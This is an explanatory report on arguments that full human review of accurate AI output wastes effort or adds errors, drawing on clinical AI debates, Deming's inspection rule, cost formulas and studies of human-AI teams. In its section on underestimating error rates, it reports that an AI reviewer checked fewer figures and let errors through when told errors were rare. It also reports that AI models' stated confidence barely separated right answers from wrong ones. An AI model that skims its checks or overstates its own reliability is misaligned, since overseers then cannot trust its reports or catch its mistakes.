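# Arguments that thorough human review of reliable AI output is wasteful or harmful

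## What is full human review of AI output, and who wants to end it?

In full human review, a person examines every output of an AI system before it takes effect and can change or reject it. Hospitals and health insurers use versions of it, as do software teams whose engineers read all the code an AI writes. Few people object to full review until the AI makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer, and some of the sharpest objections come from medicine.

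In a clinic with full human review, an AI proposes a diagnosis for every patient and a doctor must approve each one before treatment starts. Many vendors sell this set-up as the safe and responsible way to bring AI into a practice, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). In an invented example, the AI gets 950 of 1,000 diagnoses right, and the doctor, working unaided, would get 900 right. The AI error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong before any review, here 5%. The doctor spots and corrects 20 of the 50 wrong diagnoses, so the catch rate, d, is 40%. An override is a decision to replace the AI's answer with another. If the doctor also overrides 19 of the 950 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, the wrong-override rate, w, is 2%. After the doctor has reviewed all 1,000 diagnoses, 49 are wrong instead of 50. If w were 3%, 58 or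 59 would be wrong, and the patients as a group would have done better without the doctor's review.

A clinic cannot easily tell from its own records what share of AI errors its doctors catch, because a missed error looks like a correct answer until something goes wrong. Researchers therefore place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real outputs and count how many the reviewers find.

Full review has two obvious alternatives, sampled review and AI alone. In sampled review, a person examines only a share of the outputs, chosen at random or by risk. With AI alone, the output is used without a person changing or approving it. Researchers also use a broader term, "human-AI teams", for any arrangement in which a person produces the final answer after seeing the AI's output. Full review is only one such arrangement, which causes much confusion.

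### Checking, editing and deciding with advice

A doctor can check AI output, edit it, or decide the case afresh. Checking means approving or rejecting a finished diagnosis. Editing means going through a draft and changing parts of it before sending it out. For example, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in KFF's *AI: As Much Peril As Promise?* (2026) that he may have an AI draft the discharge summary for a patient who has spent a month in hospital. A doctor will normally edit such a draft before signing it. Deciding afresh means reasoning through the case with the AI's suggestion as one input.

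Many of the experiments people cite for or against review test this last kind. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. They gave 44 physicians a 20-hour course on AI, then six written cases and an AI to consult. Half the physicians received only accurate suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the suggestions, one of which named the wrong neurological disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. The first group averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%. In an American study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw systematically biased predictions than when they worked unaided.

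Both results fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Neither gives a catch rate for the clinic above. The physicians in Lahore wrote their own analyses, and the score covered those analyses as a whole. They might have done better or worse if their only task had been to approve or reject a diagnosis that was wrong.

### What "reliable" leaves out

In this dispute, a reliable AI is one with a low measured error rate on a known kind of case. This is useful but narrower than the word "reliable" suggests, because the error rate is measured on a particular set of cases at a particular time. The Digital Medicine Society warns in *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* that benchmark claims frequently overstate results in practice. Wachter told KFF that an AI that worked on its first day can get worse as the patient population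 or the medical literature changes.

An error rate also counts every error alike. One fatal mistake in 10,000 cases changes accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which no ordinary test would detect. Such an error is a rare severe failure, which happens too seldom to show in the accuracy figures but does enough harm to matter to the total. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji also objects to most of the medical evidence on the grounds that a correct diagnosis is only a step towards a healthier patient.

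### The JAMA essay

The clearest statement of the case against full review appeared in August 2026 in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA). *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) is an opinion piece by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and health-policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal Khosla, who runs a healthcare company. Drawing on the literature since January 2024, they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting information from patients, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

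Most of the figures behind this come from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated a Google system called AMIE favourably 97% of the time on drawing out the patient's complaint, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system with a budget of $8,000 for tests reached the right diagnosis in 56 difficult cases about four times as often as physicians did, and at 19.1% lower cost, but those physicians worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would normally have. On treatment, AMIE prescribed appropriately in 90% of cases and primary care physicians in 37%, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).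 It also cites a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care. Of these comparisons, only the insulin trial followed patients through treatment; the others used actors or written cases.

An AI that outperforms doctors might still benefit from a doctor's check, so the authors also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two combined. They say that people "in (or on) the loop", who approve each output or supervise from a distance, will probably make its results worse. Their main support is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human-AI teams. They also cite a trial in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 76% for physicians using GPT-4. *Why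 are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in a BMJ journal, had already pointed out in May that such results contradict an old maxim of medical informatics, that a person with a computer outperforms either one alone.

Emanuel and colleagues offer two explanations, algorithm aversion and deskilling. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust or overrule a machine even when it is known to be more accurate. They report that it appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it, and their example is endoscopists who had worked with AI. In *Ezekiel Emanuel: 'We're going to have autonomous clinical AI'* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel says that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor's corrections become more likely to introduce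 an error than to remove one. Every thousand answers would include only one error to fix and 999 right answers that the doctor could wrongly change. Whether the doctor does net harm still depends on how often they override the AI, since a doctor who almost never does so will introduce very few errors.

They make the same point with the history of chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of human and computer. This shows that a period in which teams win can end. But clinics often have neither the complete information nor the undisputed results found in chess.

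The authors would keep physicians involved in radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors and collaboration works best, and they accept that surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures still need human hands. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies still found physicians equal or superior (for example, in diagnosing one intermittent heart-rhythm disorder and in cases with atypical features), and that language models remain unpredictable under adversarial testing. They predict that autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030, but say that liability, regulation and payment are not ready for it, and that these gaps also keep researchers from running real-world tests.

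Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile piece, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. Vinay Prasad, a physician who finds the essay's central claim plausible, criticises JAMA more than he defends the essay when he answers that most essays in the journal have authors who profit from what they recommend.

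The interests matter most where the authors had to judge which studies to count. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had tested older versions of ChatGPT. That is a fair reason, although epocrates points out that GPT-4 and o3 have successors too. Newer models would presumably widen the AI's lead on such tests, but a wider lead would not show how doctors behave when they review the models' output.

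### The AMA and Robert Wachter

The AMA is the essay's most prominent institutional opponent. It prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology assists physicians. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the AMA's delegates resolved to press for laws under which autonomous clinical tools work "at the direction of the treating physician". They also opposed AI as a substitute for physician review when insurers decide what to cover, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The position on insurance comes close to full review, but the clinical one doesn't necessarily, since a physician can direct a tool without reading everything it produces.

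In August the AMA followed with *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework of five enduring responsibilities, including clinical judgment, human connection and stewardship of technology. The AMA states there that its aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". Its chief executive, John Whyte, said more bluntly in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that physicians "have to be in the loop". But he also conceded, in a remark that The Medical Republic quotes, that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks", while objecting that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. Here he defends the physician's role without claiming that a physician's check makes a good AI more accurate. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports that by October the AMA had another framework, for AI agents,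 under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence.

Wachter is harder to argue against because he concedes so much. In his book *A Giant Leap* he predicted that AI-aided physicians would provide the top tier of care and AI-only care the "economy class", and the JAMA essay was written to rebut him. He answered it, and the essayists' reply, which he published on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), quotes him as granting that AI will often outperform doctors when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors "may sometimes get in the way". But he doubts that patients can supply such facts unaided, and he thinks the essay neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments. He compares physicians to a doorman, whose other contributions become visible only after an automatic door has replaced him.

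On the first point, Wachter cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed worse when laypeople typed in the case than when it received a written vignette. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the laypeople were relaying someone else's symptoms, and described "the worst headache" of a patient's life to the AI as a bad headache. They prefer a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients by online chat and then recommended treatment. Its recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice, although the physicians had access to the AI's advice. The study is good evidence that an AI can gather its own facts, but weaker evidence about human review, because the physicians were making their own recommendations and did not have to approve or reject the AI's.

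Wachter would decide task by task whether AI needs human oversight. He welcomed a trial in Utah that lets an AI renew certain lower-risk prescriptions without a physician supervising, but he would still want a doctor for complex chronic illness and for anything emotionally charged. He also said in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on a Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) that he does not know whether anyone can repair primary care while insisting on human oversight of everything.

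### The charges and the replies

Critics say full review wastes experts' time on outputs that are nearly all correct. They also say that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI will replace more right answers than wrong ones. Their third charge is that review shifts blame, because the reviewer's signature mainly provides someone to sue. Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar of health law whom Wachter quotes in Health Populi, asks whether it is fair to leave a doctor "holding the bag" for an AI that was right the last 20 times.

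Defenders reply that a reviewer guards against rare, severe failures that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. They also say that reviewing maintains the human skills needed when the AI fails or the power goes out, and Emanuel himself accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI. The physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that someone must answer for each decision, and that this ownership is real only while the clinician "still reasons about the decision". UVA Research News summarises their commentary in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

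## When does checking everything cost more than it saves?

The charge that full review wastes experts' time is a claim about averages. It holds when, over many outputs, the errors a reviewer prevents are worth less than the reviewer's time plus the errors the reviewer introduces. For a single output, the net value of review is:

p·d·L − (1−p)·w·H − c

As before, p is the AI error rate, d the catch rate and w the wrong-override rate. The first term, the benefit, is the share of outputs the reviewer corrects times L, the loss from an uncaught error. The second term, the harm, is the share of outputs the reviewer spoils times H, the loss from a wrong override. L and H can differ a lot, since missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. The last term, c, is the cost of the check, which the organisation pays whether or not the output contains an error.

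Suppose an insurer's staff check claim decisions that an AI has drafted (the numbers here are invented). They catch 60% of wrong drafts, and each error they miss costs $500. They also spoil 1% of correct drafts, at a cost of $200 each. Each check takes two minutes, which costs $3 at $90 an hour. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 drafts contain 20 errors. The staff catch 12 of them, which saves $6,000, but they spoil about 10 correct drafts, which costs $1,960, and their time costs $3,000. Review therefore saves a net $1,040, or $1.04 per draft.

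If a better AI is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the same 1,000 drafts contain five errors. The staff catch three and save $1,500, but their wrong overrides cost $1,990 and their time still costs $3,000. Review now loses about $3.49 per draft. The staff are as good as they were before, but they have less to catch. (The example is generous to them, because people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.)

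The break-even error rate lies where the net value is zero. Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(dL + wH) = c + wH, so review breaks even at:

p = (c + wH) / (dL + wH)

For the insurer, the break-even error rate is 5/302, or about 1.7%. Above that rate it should check every draft, and below it, none. If the staff never spoiled a correct draft, the break-even rate would be 1%. If they spoiled 1% of correct drafts but worked for free, review would still lose money at any error rate below about 0.7%. So even though w is small, how often real reviewers wrongly overrule an AI matters about as much as what they are paid.

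### Deming's inspection rule

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI. A perfect inspector catches every defect and never rejects a good part, so d is 1, w is 0, and the break-even rate falls to c/L. The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming set out this rule in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*. A factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and inspect none if the share is lower. In the insurer's case, a perfect inspector would break even at an error rate of 0.6%, so the staff's mistakes nearly triple the break-even rate.

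The rule calls for inspecting either every part or none because it assumes that every part is equally likely to be defective. If checking one part is worth the money, checking the others is too, so a factory that inspects half of them could save money by inspecting either all or none.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Finding and replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, and with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In a department store, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. One transaction in 1,000 contained a mistake, which was enough to justify checking them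 all. At the television maker's costs, the same error rate would not have justified checking everything.

One of Deming's assumptions fits AI output badly. He assumed that the factory tests the finished product before shipping it, so a bad circuit leads to a repair and never reaches a customer. The $30 is then the whole loss. Often nobody checks a diagnosis or a legal filing again after the reviewer approves it, so L has to include any resulting harm to the patient or client.

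### When the rule fails

Deming's rule also needs an error rate that is stable, known and about the same for every item.

Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, analysed several manufacturing cases in which the rule called for inspecting everything, and found that doing so had saved money. He stressed that the rule is valid only while control charts show a steady process and no batches from a faulty period get in. Deming hoped that factories would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting. In several of the cases, this had not happened after a long time, and full inspection stayed necessary indefinitely. The need for a steady process is also a concern with AI systems, because their error rates can drift.

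A separate problem is that a stable process may be too new for anyone to have measured its error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how much evidence an organisation needs before it can stop checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below break-even, it must audit a number of outputs roughly equal to three divided by the break-even rate, and find no errors. For the insurer, that means about 180 clean drafts in a row. The auditors would also have to be more careful than the ordinary staff. If they caught only 60% of errors, 180 clean audits would show only that the true rate was below about 2.8%, which is well above break-even.

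Auditing a sample measures p well but is a poor way to catch errors. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, gives the example of a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. The next batch of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of containing no defects, and inspecting 510 of them without finding any raises that only to 99.8%. But a single bad part from such a supplier is strong evidence that something has changed, so it makes sense to inspect everything until the supplier has fixed the problem. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" under Deming's rule still means inspecting enough to know that the process is stable. For lots whose defect rate is unknown, *A Bayes Sequential Sampling Inspection Plan* (Chernoff and Ray, 1965) develops a method in which the results so far determine whether to continue inspecting.

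The most common difficulty is probably that some errors cost more than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) covers software that reads fields from financial documents. Review pays there only if the AI's accuracy on a field is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the share of fields still wrong after review, c is the cost of a check and L is the loss from an error. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a check costs $1 and leaves an error in one field in 1,000. If a wrong postcode costs $5, checking postcodes pays only when the AI gets fewer than 79.9% of them right. If a wrong payment amount costs $5,000, checking amounts pays at any accuracy below 99.88%. With an AI that is 99% accurate on both, it is worth checking the amounts but not the postcodes, so any single policy for the whole document would be wrong.

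*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) accounts for unequal losses by adding up money instead of counting cases. Compared with reviewing every payment, automation saves the cost of each skipped check but loses the value of the fraud a reviewer would have stopped. It also gains the value of the fraud that the AI blocks and a reviewer would have let through, which is the same as the wrong-override term. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) decide case by case whether to ask a person. Their method weighs the expected improvement against the cost of asking, which they note can change with a specialist's workload or a patient's urgency. It did about as well as the alternatives or better in three settings, one of which used simulated human responses.

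The formula also treats the length of a check as fixed, but a reviewer can look for 30 seconds or for an hour. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute finds less than the one before. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there, a caught error takes ten minutes to repair and an uncaught one takes ten hours to undo. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the AI's outputs contain errors. Above that rate, a reviewer who minimises total time checks a better AI's work more briefly, so the same 0.85% of outputs get through with errors. A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops. The exact result depends on how the search is modelled, and Lijo finds that it holds only roughly if the reviewer stops at the first error.

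### What review costs in practice

The $3 check is cheap by the standards of professional work. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI estimated that an expert needed 404 minutes on average ($361) to do a task and 109 minutes ($86) to assess an AI's attempt at it. The experts reported their own task times, while the assessment time is how long graders took to compare deliverables, which may be longer than a check at work. Lijo points out that, on these figures, even an instant, flawless AI could make such work only 3.7 times faster if someone still reviewed every output. At $86 a check and an AI error rate of 1%, even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying only if an uncaught error cost more than $8,600.

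The best data on queues come from software. Programmers submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews and approves before it takes effect. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a study by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. After firms adopted AI coding agents, the number of pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The economists estimate that labour spent on review grew by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. Firms resolved only 13.7% more of the tasks on their lists.

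Other figures support this. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that the average human-submitted change at Meta roughly doubled in length in a year and that each developer submitted 51% more changes. The share that colleagues review within 24 hours is falling, and Meta has begun to let routine, low-risk changes through with minimal human involvement. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks in general, of which review is one. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the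 survey's sponsor sells AI code review and stands to benefit from that result.

A queue shows that review takes a lot of time, but not that the time is wasted. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports after firms adopted the agents, which Woodruff takes as a sign that reviewers were catching the extra mistakes. But bug reports would also have stayed flat if the new code had been sound and review unnecessary. Woodruff's reading seems likelier, since reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change and the economists' model estimates that the incoming code was of lower quality. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites older, less encouraging data from the analytics company Faros AI, which found in 2025 that teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, but still had 9% more bugs. The AI was not clearly reliable enough in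 either data set for the critics' argument to apply, so the figures are better evidence about c than about whether review is worthwhile.

Time spent reviewing also leaves less time for other work. Xu and Poonacha K. studied open-source projects after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). Less experienced contributors produced more code, but it needed more rework. The core developers, who know the projects best, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Hiring doesn't quickly fix this, because reviewing well depends on knowing the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews.

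For this reason, an expert's wage can understate c. The true cost of a check is the value of what the expert would otherwise have done with the time. If the insurer's staff could have used those two minutes to save $8 on a difficult claim, c is $8, and the break-even error rate rises from 1.7% to 3.3%.

In medicine, review can also delay treatment. The harm to a patient who waits for a doctor's approval is part of c, and in an emergency it may be the largest part. The evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence in software. In the insulin trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients using an AI reached their optimal dose weeks sooner than patients under standard care. But the trial compared two whole ways of delivering care, so it does not show how much of the difference came from waiting for a clinician's approval.

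### Who estimates the losses, and can checking get cheaper?

Defenders of review can accept the formula but distrust its inputs, since nobody observes L directly. Michel Baudin's blog calls Deming's rule "logically unimpeachable" except that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. If the insurer's uncaught errors cost $5,000 each instead of $500, the break-even rate falls to about 0.17%. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, review would then gain about $10 per draft instead of losing $3.49. A single average for L also hides rare severe failures, which need a separate term in the formula.

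The error rate is also easy to understate. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested 72 combinations of AI model, set-up and task on document work of the kind financial firms do. In 57 of them, the AI got at least one case entirely right, which is all a typical demonstration shows. Only 32 met a stricter standard that included 99% accuracy across repeated runs.

The people who make these estimates often gain from a low one. A vendor sells more if its product needs no supervision, and a manager who drops review saves c at once, while the losses may fall on customers years later. Suppose the insurer bears only $300 of each $500 loss and its customers bear the rest. At an error rate of 2%, review still gives the insurer and its customers a combined net gain of $1.04 per draft, but the insurer alone loses $1.36, so it will want to stop. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and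 Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a similar conflict inside organisations. In its model, a worker decides how carefully to check the AI by weighing the effort against the worker's own share of the loss, while the institution has more at stake, so even a perfectly rational worker can check too little. A small difference in checking skill can also tip a worker from careful checking to none. Estimates can be biased upward too, since professionals paid to review have a reason to overstate what an uncaught error costs.

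Underestimating p also wastes more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does saves about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has to undo the missed errors (provided the AI's true error rate is more than ten times break-even). A reviewer who believes the AI makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that could look up any of nine figures in a financial brief. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the reviewer knew it, no errors got through. When the instructions instead gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but AI reviewers like this one are already in wide use.

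The critics also assume that c is fixed, but AI can lower it. If better tools cut the insurer's check from $3 to $1, the break-even error rate drops from 1.7% to about 1%, so review saves money even with a more accurate AI than before. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that it is rational to skim when a mistake feels remote, and that the remedy is to make an AI's claims easy to challenge. Ahuja measured one way of doing this. When an AI gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer had to inspect 100% of its output because there was no basis for skipping anything. When the AI had to cite its source and state its confidence for each item, the share fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. This depends on the AI's stated confidence reflecting its accuracy. When the models summarised real company filings, their stated confidence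 was barely better than chance at separating right statements from wrong ones.

Software teams have had mixed results when trying to reduce the work of checking. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI to help with review found it no easier to keep up with the volume. They found it more useful to have authors do more of the work before submitting code and to reserve reviewers' attention for the most important concerns. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, by Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), 239 practitioners were willing to review AI-written code if it came with a clear purpose, evidence of testing and a person accountable for it. Otherwise, the reviewer has to fill in what is missing, and an expert can spend most of a morning approving a change that an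 AI wrote in seconds.

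## Do people make better AI output worse when they rework it?

When an AI is better at a task than the people using it, the people usually do worse with its help than the AI would have done alone. But most of the experiments that found this had people make their own decisions instead of checking finished work. How much of this loss would also occur in review depends on what causes it.

### What 106 experiments found

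Emanuel and colleagues cite as their main support a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pools 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare 370 results from very different tasks, it uses Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is strict because an organisation doesn't always know in advance whether its staff or its AI is better.

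For this dispute, the average matters less than whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from one study, on both of which the AI was right 73% of the time. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone.

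These figures give minimums for the catch rate and the wrong-override rate. For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 73 right and the team got 69 right, so the participants changed at least four of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. Their wrong-override rate was therefore at least 5.5%, and higher if they also corrected some of the AI's errors. In the bird task, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors, a catch rate of at least 63%. Both rates depend on the task as well as the person. An AI that is wrong 27% of the time is also far from reliable, so both rates could differ for a better one.

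The type of work mattered too. Working as a team lowered performance when the task was to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but not when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The second estimate is based on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero, though the difference between the two estimates is statistically significant. Results also varied greatly between experiments, almost none of which can have used GPT-4, released in March 2023, or anything newer.

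Most of the participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. In those conditions, human–AI teams did slightly better than either the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12). In conditions without feedback, they did slightly worse than the stronger of the two (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

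This is a correlation across studies that differ in other ways, and none of them varied feedback by design. It also gives only limited support to the case for review, because reviewers at work often never find out which approvals were mistakes, so the experiments without feedback may be the more realistic ones. In three studies with case-by-case data, when participants had enough information to learn anything, they learned to go along with the better AI, which closes the gap mostly by reducing the person's influence on the result.

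Later reviews of clinical studies are consistent with these findings. Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues. AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians also did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when they and the AI worked in sequence, and full review looks more like working in sequence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies up to October 2025, most of which reported benefits for teams. That is compatible with the critics' claim, because a team can do better than the clinician but worse than the AI. Most of those studies measured short-term task performance, which is weak evidence about what happened to patients.

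### Merali's consultants, analysts and managers

The most striking results with modern language models come from Merali (2025), *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Merali, an economist at Yale, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks of about 26 minutes from their own professions. Some participants worked without AI, and the others each had one of 13 models, which varied widely in size and age. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. Participants earned $15 for a task and another $15 if it was graded 5 or higher.

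On the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali found that people averaged a grade of 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it. When the models did these tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6. But the people using the models averaged near 4.35 whichever model they had.

The effect of adding a person depended on the model. The weakest models scored between 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and people using them reached about 4.3, which was better than either the model or an unaided person. The strongest models scored between about 5 and 6 alone, but people using them reached only about 4.3. Merali concludes that people can improve output that is slightly better than their own, but lower the quality of much better output towards their own level.

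The flat line is probably not due to chance. Among people using AI, the estimated change in grade for each tenfold increase in computing power was −0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. This range allows for a small rise, but not the half-point rise that the models achieved alone. Another of Merali's calculations shows grades rising with the model's release date, but it counts participants who had no AI as users of the oldest model, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI.

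### Was it the editing or the prompting?

Merali's participants had a task and a chatbot, rather than a finished report to approve. Those with a strong model could have gotten an excellent report from the AI and made it worse by editing, or failed to get an excellent report in the first place, for example by pasting in half the instructions or asking only for an outline. On average, participants rated their use of the AI at 3.59 out of 5, so some of them probably wrote much of the work themselves.

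Only the loss from editing is evidence about review, because a reviewer starts with the AI's finished attempt and so can't prompt it badly. Merali's grades do not separate the loss from editing from the loss from bad prompting. However, the website participants used to access the models recorded what they did, so comparing the AI's replies with the work they handed in could separate the two.

The pay makes the result stranger. Someone with one of the best models could have pasted in the whole task, submitted the reply unread and probably earned the bonus. Most participants evidently did something else. They may not have known how good their model was, or they may not have felt free to hand in its work unchanged. (Merali paid nothing for grades of 0 or 1, which typically went to work that ignored the instructions or showed evidence of "bot usage".)

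It is also unclear whether people were pulling the work towards their own level. If each final grade were a weighted average of the person's own standard and the model's, the results with the strongest models would imply a weight of about one third on the model. But with the same weights, people using the weakest models would have scored around 3.5, and they scored 4.3. Merali also suggests that people work until the result seems good enough and then stop, which fits the results better. A better model would then save them time without raising the quality. Tasks did take less time with newer models, although among AI users alone the trend with computing power is too weak to be sure of.

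Two medical trials suggest that the way people use an AI matters a great deal. In the GPT-4 trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, the physicians who scored so far below the AI had an ordinary chatbot, and about a third of the participants had never used generative AI before. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a new trial with the same written cases and scoring system but a customised version of GPT-4. The 70 doctors pasted the whole case into it, and it produced its own assessment and a commentary on where it agreed and disagreed with theirs.

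In this trial, 27 doctors could see the AI's opinion before giving their own, and they averaged 85%. The other 43 answered first, averaging 75%, and rose to 82% after consulting the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%. The gap between the AI and the doctors using it was therefore two to five points, down from about 16, although the AI was no better than before. Some of the improvement may be due to the doctors' experience, since only 8% of them were new to generative AI. The commentary may also have made them less inclined to overrule the AI. Even so, much of the original loss seems to have come from a poor way of working that an organisation could fix.

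Neither group of doctors did better than the AI, and the remaining gap isn't statistically significant. But Everett and colleagues scored only 30 of the AI's own answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

The trial mainly tested whether the doctor or the AI should assess a case first, and the order made no clear difference to the overall score. But the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. When doctors answered first, the AI's opinion in effect served as a review of their work, and it led to better decisions in 52 cases and worse ones in 12.

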